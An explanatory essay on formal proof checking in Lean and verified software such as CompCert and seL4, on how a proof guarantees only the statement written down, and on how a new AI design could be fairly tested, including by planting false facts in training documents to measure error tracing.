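Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a language model writes a convincing but invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. The model's errors waste time, but Lean won't accept a false theorem unless the kernel has a fault or someone has added a false axiom.

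Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts first translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in that language. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

The same approach works for software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved that its main translation stages preserve the meaning of a program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in every one, but CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. Such proofs take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel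 with about 8,700 lines of C code, took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

A proof only guarantees the statement that someone wrote down. Lean accepts this one:

`example : 12 * 5 - 68 = 0 := rfl`

When Lean treats numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative, it defines subtracting a larger number from a smaller one as 0. A subtraction that most people would expect to give −8 therefore gives 0. A proof using this definition is valid, but someone who meant ordinary subtraction has proved the wrong theorem. Software can have the same problem. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

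Most factual claims cannot be proved from axioms. If a user entered Tolley's birthday as an assumption, Lean could prove that she turned 30 on 14 March 1901. It could not establish the birthday itself, which requires a parish register or some other record. Nor could it establish a drug's side effects or what a court decided.

### What would show that a new foundation is better?

A fair test would compare the new system with a conventional model that has search, training to abstain when unsure, and a separate checker. Both should use similar amounts of computing power for training and for each answer, and have access to the same documents. The new system would need to give fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones, on subjects that neither developer had used to tune its system. If the advantage also held at several model sizes, it would be much less likely to be the result of a lucky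 configuration.

If the conventional system answered 5% of questions wrongly and the new one 3%, testing each on about 1,500 questions would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Models that trace their answers to training text need another test, because their claimed advantage is that developers can find and correct the source of an error. Researchers could plant several hundred false facts in the training documents, have each system identify the documents behind its wrong answers, and then correct or remove those documents. For a conventional model with search, they would also plant the facts in its searchable collection. The new design would be better if it identified more of the planted documents and developers could remove the false answers with less work and without damaging correct ones.
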